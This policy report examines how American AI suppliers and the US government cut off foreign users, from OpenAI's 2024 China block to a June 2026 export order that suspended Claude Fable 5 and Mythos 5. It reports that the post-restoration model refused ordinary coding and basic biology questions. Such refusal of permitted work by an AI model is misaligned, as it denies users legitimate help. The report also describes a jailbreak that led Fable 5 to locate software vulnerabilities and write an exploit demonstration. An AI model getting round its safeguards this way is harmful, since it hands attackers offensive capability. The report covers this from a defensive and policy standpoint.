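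Semafor called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, overlooking OpenAI's cutoff the year before. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has spent 15 years at international law firms in China, was more careful, telling the news agency AFP, in remarks TRT World carried, that no major American AI company had previously imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because many of the companies concerned had already chosen Chinese models, but he expected people to ask whether other suppliers would follow.

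In July 2026, OpenAI and Google still served the kind of customer that Anthropic had excluded ten months earlier. Both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

### Did any law require it?

No published American law seems to have required OpenAI to block China in 2024. Lu lists the measures then under discussion. In January the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In May Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed AI models, and that month members of Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the department power over such exports. None of these proposals bound OpenAI in July. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria were under broad American sanctions at the time, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for caution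 there that it did not have in China.

In its statement, Anthropic attributed its regional restrictions in general to "legal, regulatory, and security risks," but it cited no statute that required the ownership rule. It also called for strong export controls, so it was asking the government to restrict China further after going beyond the government's existing requirements itself.

The Singapore sales are the best evidence that the rule was voluntary. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that Washington accuses of links to the Chinese military, but Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026) describes the sales as entirely legal. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports that American controls applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not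 a restricted location. By then Washington restricted a few of the most advanced models, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* confirms that there was no blanket ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies. If OpenAI could lawfully sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in July 2026, probably no law forbade Anthropic from doing the same in September 2025, when the rules were if anything looser.

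Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, whatever country they access them from. Anthropic already had this policy, and McGuire wanted the government to require it of all providers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted while Washington was tightening controls on China. This may have influenced them, since a company that expects a ban may prefer to choose its own date and wording. Each company still made its own decision, and they set different rules for whom to cut off.

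### The cutoffs side by side

The table includes Microsoft's decision of October 2024, because it ended a service that many people had been using as a replacement for OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI, July 2024 | Microsoft Azure, October 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two weeks | Four to seven days | None |
| Who lost access | Developers calling the API from unsupported regions | Individual developers in mainland China | Organisations under control from unsupported regions, wherever they operate |
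| What remained | The same models through Azure, plus Chinese and open models | Chinese and open models | Other American models outside China, plus Chinese and open models |
| Duration | Still in force in November 2026 | Still business customers only in June 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Microsoft, citing local rules | Anthropic |

Anthropic's rule may have been less harsh in practice than the entry for notice suggests. The company changed its terms overnight, but it did not find every affected customer that quickly. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) describes how Ant had been giving employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and Anthropic was still working to close such routes ten months after the change. A large company willing to break the rule could evidently keep its access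 for some time, while a smaller one that read the new terms and obeyed them lost access at once.

None of the three decisions came with an end date or published conditions for restoring access. A Chinese-owned company can regain access to Claude by finding a new majority owner, which is impractical for most, and a developer in Shanghai would have to move elsewhere to regain access.

### The policies in late 2026

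OpenAI still bases its restrictions mainly on location. Its help page *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* says that people outside the supported countries and territories cannot sign up or create an API key. *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* adds that customers who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in from an unsupported one.

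OpenAI does not bar companies from its tools solely because they are Chinese-owned. It told the Financial Times in July 2026 that it lets "certain companies" based in China or under Chinese ownership use its tools in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. OpenAI chooses these companies and can withdraw their access. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. It disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it.

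Anthropic has kept its ownership rule and put more effort into enforcing it. Its terms already barred Alibaba from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Alibaba had also forbidden its employees to use the tool, after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee described the code as a March experiment intended to stop account abuse.

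### Refusing a service and withdrawing one

China was never on OpenAI's or Anthropic's list of supported countries, and OpenAI's guidelines warned that people in unsupported countries might have their accounts blocked or suspended. Developers told Lu that the 2024 barrier was not new and that OpenAI had only made it official. Anthropic described its change as making its terms "true to the spirit" of its policies. On this view, both companies were enforcing an old refusal, so the two episodes are not evidence of how suppliers treat customers they have agreed to serve, and a country on the supported list would have no reason to worry.

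The objection depends on a real distinction between blocking people from a service the supplier never offered them and withdrawing it from customers the supplier had accepted under its published terms. The test is whether the customer was complying with those terms the day before the cutoff. A developer in Shanghai who called OpenAI's API directly was not, so for that developer the 2024 block enforced an existing refusal. The same was probably true for most of those who lost access that July.

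But enforcement can still take away something people depend on. OpenAI had served API calls from China for more than a year and, since the API is metered, earned money from them. The Batch reports that many startups, in China and elsewhere, relied on OpenAI's models. Lu points out that companies had put up with VPNs, paid intermediaries and unstable connections to keep using them, which they would hardly have done if Chinese models had been as good. Their reliance had limits, though. Chinese rivals immediately offered to take over OpenAI's customers, and The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025) reports that Chinese coders "shrugged" and turned to open models, then mostly Meta's.

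These developers had taken a known risk, and it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI wronged them. But the supplier's tolerance had come to look like permission, and that matters for the security of access. A user who has had eighteen months of working service will plan on having it next month, whatever the terms say. Because the supplier can end tolerated access without breaking any promise, it is less secure than access under a contract, even if the two feel the same from day to day.

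The objection fails altogether for two other groups. The first, individual developers on Azure, had followed the rules by using what Yicai Global called the only compliant channel to OpenAI's models in mainland China. In June, Microsoft had published its guide for people leaving OpenAI, and less than four months later it gave individuals a few days to leave Azure as well.

The second group is the foreign subsidiaries that Anthropic excluded in September 2025. The German manufacturer with a Chinese parent could sign up for Claude under the terms in force in August 2025 but no longer qualified in September, though nothing about the company had changed. The executive who briefed the Financial Times spoke of closing "a loophole", which implies that companies using it had been within the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) also described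 the change as widening existing restrictions to cover overseas operations.

It is hard to estimate how many customers were in this position, and Anthropic's announcement gave no number. The expected revenue loss suggests substantial business, but some of that revenue will have come from firms that were already breaking the older rules, for example by connecting from inside China, and the published figure does not separate the two groups. The companies named in the press were large technology groups with their own AI models, so they are not very representative of customers such as a mid-sized manufacturer that only wanted a programming assistant.

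The subsidiaries are a closer precedent for an outsider state than the developers in Shanghai, who gained access unnoticed. Such a state would presumably have some agreement with the single project, much as the German manufacturer had acceptable terms until Anthropic rewrote them. Anthropic did so because of who owned the manufacturer, which its managers could not change and had not been asked about when they signed up.

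## The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves whom to stop serving. In June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic by issuing an order. Anthropic shut down its two newest models and told customers it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5. The programme gives selected organisations early access for defensive security work. According to Fortune (2026), institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea,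 had received Mythos models through the programme.

Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each request. Requests that looked like dangerous security or biology work went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or were refused. At launch, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions were not passed to Opus.

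### From launch to return

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

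One official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The models were still online when that deadline passed at 2:30. The formal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

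Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a stated export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

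Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, and the two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed under the original order.

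On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon afterwards to customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Mythos 5 took longer to return to Glasswing's foreign members. When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the partners who had not been on Lutnick's list.

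### Why Americans lost the models too

Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreign persons include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated outside the United States.

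Suppose a bank in Chicago had one Indian programmer on a temporary work visa. If she sent a request to Fable 5, Anthropic would have broken the order, but it would have seen only the bank's credential. Anthropic had checked identity documents for only some of its users, and it had no time to check the rest. It could apply for licences only individually, which might have worked for a few dozen security partners, but not for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

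The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the model's weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Lutnick's second letter exempted the organisations it named, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, so nobody had to check anyone's nationality. If the first letter had done the same, many American customers would probably have kept both models while customers abroad lost them.

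Foreign users may have benefited from the clumsiness of the first order, because it also hit Americans and gave them their own reasons to want it lifted. The National Security Agency was among those who lost access to the newest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. American companies would have had much less reason to object to an order that spared them.

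### Why allies got no exception

Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so the order formally changed little for them. It ended access to the models in the countries Anthropic served, most of which were allies of the United States or at least on good terms with it.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion, meaning that someone permitted to use the models might pass their capabilities to military intelligence services in China, Russia or another country of concern. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the rule behind this reasoning applies to specific countries, and that nobody had used it before to demand a licence for every foreigner in the world. The order's legality was doubtful enough that one customer sued.

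SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had access to Mythos through Glasswing, and its alleged ties to China alarmed US officials. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off and Anthropic did so right away. SK Telecom denied having any such ties. The case may partly explain why the government did not exempt allies as a group, if officials believed that a large company in an allied country could give China access.

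But the same episode shows that the government had a narrower remedy. When it objected to SK Telecom, Anthropic removed that partner, and the later worldwide order had no further effect on the company. Anthropic could presumably have removed other partners in the same way.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports another explanation, from an administration official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that view, any foreign access was a risk while American systems were still exposed, whoever the user was. Being an ally would help only if the government could quickly confirm that a particular foreign user was safe, and on 12 June it did not try to find a way to do that.

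Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he had "no words" for a government that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### What customers still had

Every other Anthropic model stayed online, including Opus 4.8, which had been the company's flagship until 9 June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by four points on the Intelligence Index, a rough measure of capability that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. No other model scored between them. Most customers who went back to Opus 4.8 were therefore using the best remaining model on that index, at half the price of Fable 5.

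Fable 5 had also been public for only three days. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it, but few can have rebuilt much of their work around it by then. A shutdown after a year of use would have been much more disruptive, even with the same four-point gap.

The loss was probably greater for Glasswing's members. They used Mythos 5 because Anthropic had removed some of the security safeguards that made Fable 5 unsuitable for their work, a difference that an index of general ability doesn't measure. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the cutoff had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

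### The dispute over the cause

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials himself. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

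White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the government's account the day after the shutdown. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could unlock the abilities of a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly used export controls. Another official spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

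Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour and left the rest of the safeguards intact. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the vulnerabilities the company had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

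Anthropic has better evidence than the government on the severity of this flaw. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and the government published no technical findings. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders would ask.

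The government's technical evaluators also seem to have been fairly impressed by the safeguards. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

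The government still had reason to worry, because Anthropic had held Mythos back as too dangerous for general release and had justified releasing Fable 5 by citing the strength of its safeguards. A minor bypass can indicate that a worse one is possible, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official who had read Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos could sensibly decide to act before that happened. But this argument concerns future bypasses, and it would apply to Fable 5 even if Amazon had found nothing.

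The charge that Amodei refused to cooperate is partly true. The government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and Anthropic kept them online until it had a legal order. Whether it also refused to fix the flaw is disputed. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down, and that Anthropic never refused a fix. If that is right, Anthropic had nothing specific to repair when the 90 minutes began. By the end of Friday, however, the company knew roughly what the complaint was, since Amodei had learned enough during the day's calls to argue that the bypass was narrow.

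Amazon's report also doesn't explain the whole order, because Mythos 5 was never open to the public and its users didn't need a jailbreak to reach its security abilities. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report, based on two anonymous White House officials, that the administration had been considering export controls on Anthropic's models for several weeks. This fits the earlier alarm over SK Telecom and suggests that Amazon's report determined the timing of an action officials already had in mind.

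Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for an earlier dispute. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The dispute may well have made the government less patient on 12 June, even if it was not the reason for the order.

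### The terms of restoration

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 had diverted some requests to Opus 4.8 since its launch, but the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, also in The Batch, reports that customers were complaining within days that the model restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would try to reduce the false alarms. A bargain between the company and one government thus left users around the world with a somewhat more restricted model than the one they had lost.

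Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

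Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into an attack, or was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument of 12 June, although Anthropic would still have proposed the score for its own model.

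None of these commitments directly benefits foreign customers or their governments. Anthropic did not promise them notice of a future order, and the US government did not promise to exempt them from one. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls completely four days later, but the withdrawal does not prevent him from reimposing them with another letter.

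### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also intervened in OpenAI's next release while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

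OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. The White House later cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

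This was a delay of about two weeks rather than a cutoff, since nobody lost a model they were already using. A delay can still hurt a customer who plans a product around a promised model, but the customer's existing software keeps running. A government that wants to keep a new capability from foreign users for a while also attracts much less attention by delaying a launch than by shutting off a model already in use.

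OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to it. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners". OpenAI was deciding how to answer the request two weeks after Anthropic had turned down a similar one and received an export order. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the government's voluntary process.

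The government's request to OpenAI is some evidence against the theory that the June order was meant only to punish Anthropic. After the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The government then applied that policy to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though by making a request before launch.

### The order and the earlier cutoffs

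The order affected the two models differently:

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | None | None |
| Who lost access | All customers, including Americans | All approved partners, including US agencies |
| What remained | Opus 4.8, Anthropic's other models and competitors' models | The same models, with no close substitute for Mythos 5's security work |
| Duration | 19 days on Anthropic's platforms, slightly longer through cloud resellers | 14 days until the exemption for listed US organisations, at least 18 days for other partners |
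| Who decided | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic closed the model to everyone | The same, with the department choosing who returned first |

Users had less warning than in any of the earlier cases. Anthropic's ownership rule had also come without notice, but the company then had to identify the customers it applied to. In June 2026 it did not need to, because it disabled both models for every customer on the same evening.

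The shutdown was also wider than the earlier cutoffs, though it took less away from each user. In 2024, a developer in Shanghai lost direct access to all of OpenAI's models, whereas a developer in Berlin in 2026 lost only the supplier's two newest models and could switch to its Opus 4.8. But the developer in Shanghai could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, while no reseller could offer Fable 5 in Berlin.

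The cutoff was also by far the shortest, lasting less than three weeks. One likely reason is that it arose from a government complaint that Anthropic could answer with a new classifier and some promises, while the others came from lasting OpenAI and Anthropic policies about whom to serve. Anthropic also had strong reasons to answer quickly, since it was losing business at home and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month.

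In the earlier cases, the suppliers themselves had turned customers away. In June 2026 the US government made the decision, and for a state that depends on foreign AI this is the most important difference. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers, who were still eligible under its published terms, but it could not. A foreign ministry that had chosen the most reliable supplier, paid on time and followed every rule would still have lost Fable 5 that evening, along with everyone else.

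Anthropic's wish to keep its customers helped them after the order, because it gave the company a reason to negotiate. But the talks were between Anthropic and the US government. Semafor reported that in late June foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get the models back, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

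## Legal powers to cut off foreign users and the remedies they have

A business that loses access to a model has very little recourse under its contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend any part of the service if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to send written notice, but the notice may arrive after the service stops. Anthropic is not liable for losses caused by the suspension.

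OpenAI's standard contract for businesses is somewhat more favorable to customers. The comparison below uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the agreement, shows that a newer version, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the same limits on refunds and damages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without cause | 30 days' notice | No general right before the agreed term ends |
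| Stopping service to obey the law | Immediately, on a reasonable belief that the law forbids it | Immediately if necessary, when the law requires it |
| Other grounds for suspension | Breach, a risk to the service, a vendor's withdrawal, a material rise in costs | Breach or a security emergency |
| Most a customer can usually recover | 12 months' fees, but nothing for a permitted suspension | 12 months' fees |
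| Wait before arbitration | 45 days | 60 days |

Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a month on Claude. If Anthropic ended the contract without the promised 30 days' notice, the firm could claim at most $240,000. The terms also exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, which would make up most of the firm's losses. If Anthropic suspended the service on one of the permitted grounds, the firm could claim nothing.

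OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. This matters little to a customer who pays only for what it uses, because its charges stop when the service does. It matters more to a customer who has committed to a minimum spend. The agreement excuses both sides from failures caused by government action, "except for payment obligations". Under a literal reading of that clause, the customer could still owe the minimum for a service that its supplier's government had shut down. An arbitrator might reject that reading, but the customer would have to argue against it.

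These claims may also fail even if the government's order was unlawful. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law forbids the service, so it would have been within its rights to obey an order that a court later struck down. OpenAI's wording does not mention belief, which gives its customers a slightly better argument that an unlawful order never "required" anything. OpenAI would presumably answer that government action excused it anyway.

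American customers may have had the best contractual complaint in June 2026. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve a company whose staff were all US citizens, but Anthropic closed Fable 5 to such companies too because it could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic could have argued that its belief was reasonable in the circumstances, or that checking everyone's nationality would have materially raised its costs, but both grounds apply less clearly to these companies than to a customer in Seoul.

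### When a supplier redraws its map

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its regional rules part of the contract. Customers and their users may not access the service outside the supported countries, and a customer who does so risks suspension. OpenAI publishes only a list of supported countries, so it could exclude a country by removing it from that list on its website.

OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of contract changes that materially affect customers, unless it needs the change to comply with the law. It also protects orders signed by both sides from most later changes. But a separate clause lets OpenAI update its list of supported countries "from time to time", and the list is not among the policies named in the protection for signed orders. A customer in a newly excluded country would have to argue that removing the country from the list changed the agreement itself. That argument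 seems fair, but it would only delay the loss of access.

Anthropic's current terms also delay changes for 30 days, except for those that respond to a change in law. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule of September 2025 with immediate effect and did not attribute it to any new law. If the contracts then in force had the same 30-day clause, a German manufacturer with a Chinese parent company, for example, had a decent claim to another month of access to Claude, though few companies would hire lawyers over that.

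### How one letter can stop a service

The US government's power over suppliers comes mostly from the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what companies may send out of the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Normally the bureau publishes a rule describing a product and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. Companies and their foreign customers can all read the rule.

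An is-informed letter, the kind Anthropic received, imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without publication or public comment. The company breaks the law if it continues the restricted activity without a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, and warns that rules made this way are volatile and open to sudden reversal.

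The letter goes to the supplier, and the supplier's customers have no right to see it. Bloomberg published the June letter on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, according to the Harvard Law Review. Until then, customers had to rely on Anthropic's description of the order that cut off their service.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act's text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, permits interim controls, including "by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress foresaw letters of this kind.

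But the interim power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out how the government decides which technologies count. That process must include a public notice and comment period. Mayer Brown calls Commerce's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model novel, which suggests that frontier models had not gone through the process before June. If so, Commerce used the interim power before the identification it depends on. The government could reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment, but it would still have to explain the reference to identified technology.

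The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). It lets the bureau require a licence when an export might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries. The bureau lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the members of two further country groups.

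Canada is not on that list, but the rule may still apply to sales there, because goods can reach China through a buyer in a friendly country and a rule against diversion is meant to prevent that. A letter covering one suspect distributor in Canada would therefore be easy to defend. But the June letter covered every foreigner in the world and, according to the Harvard Law Review, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Mayer Brown found the worldwide reach unprecedented but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a real basis for concern.

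### Is remote use an export?

Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. When someone in Seoul uses the model, the weights stay on the supplier's machines and only the answer goes to Korea. Putting a copy of the weights in a Korean data centre would look much more like an ordinary export.

To cut off a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if the supplier has released technology or source code to that person. Suppose a chip company in Ohio shows a Canadian engineer a controlled processor design. The law treats this as an export to Canada, because she now knows the design and could take it home. If she asks Fable 5 a question instead, she sees an answer but not the model's weights, architecture or code.

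The bureau's past statements favour the view that this is not a release. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology, and that potential access does not either, because the technology itself stays hidden. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions the bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. According to the firm's summary, remote access to such software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.

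Those opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, and companies across the industry had based their compliance on them. An agency may change its reading of its own rules, but a change made in a confidential letter is harder to defend while the old reading is still public.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation: a user who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities without seeing its weights. On this argument, giving someone access transfers the technology, only more slowly. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has complained for months about Chinese laboratories using distillation in this way.

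The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, with a lot of effort. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so it is hard to see why a chatbot's answer should count as a release merely because someone could laboriously work backwards from it.

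One weakness of the comparison is that the regulations explicitly exclude object code but not model answers, so the government could argue that the exclusion covers only object code. A simpler objection to the distillation argument is scale. The campaigns that Anthropic described involved hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges. That might justify treating bulk collection as a transfer of technology, but the June order also covered users like a hospital in Leeds that sends a few hundred questions a day, and the argument barely applies to them.

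Rozenshtein raises a different theory, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon, the answer might be controlled technology, and the supplier has clearly released it to the user. This seems the most natural way to apply export law to a chatbot. But it covers only dangerous answers, so it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if the supplier's filters can't stop those answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers.

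Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely to the public. Fable 5 was on general sale, though Mythos 5 never was. But this defence conflicts with the main one, because a supplier that insists its users never receive the model will struggle to argue that it has distributed the model to the public.

The claim that ordinary remote use is an export looks weak under the rules in force in June 2026. A court might still have deferred to the government on national security, but no court has had to decide the question.

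The United States has firmer authority over remote services under its sanctions laws, which the Treasury Department administers. Its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, so applying them doesn't require settling what counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review doubts that the government could have used sanctions law for the June order, because that law protects the flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign threats to American technology might have supplied a basis, but it concerns imports and refers to foreign adversaries. These limits are mildly reassuring for Britain or South Korea, but the dispute over exports would make little difference to a country under broad US sanctions.

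### The missing rule and the pending bill

Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 under the Biden administration, came closer to the subject by putting the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. Accounts differ on what happened to it. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately after returning to office, while the Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. Mayer Brown says only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, and Reddie likewise describes its entry for model weights as unenforced.

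The official source for the May date is a Commerce press release of 13 May 2025, whose title announces the rule's "rescission", so the rule was not repealed immediately in January. But a press release does not remove a regulation, which normally takes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In late June 2026, more than a year later, two specialist accounts still described the rule as unenforced. Commerce most likely announced the repeal and stopped enforcing the rule but left its text formally in place. Confirming this would require checking whether the Federal Register carried a notice.

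Whether the rule survives matters less to foreign API users, who never receive the model weights it covered, than to anyone hoping to hold a copy of an American model. If it does survive, Commerce could start enforcing it without writing a new one.

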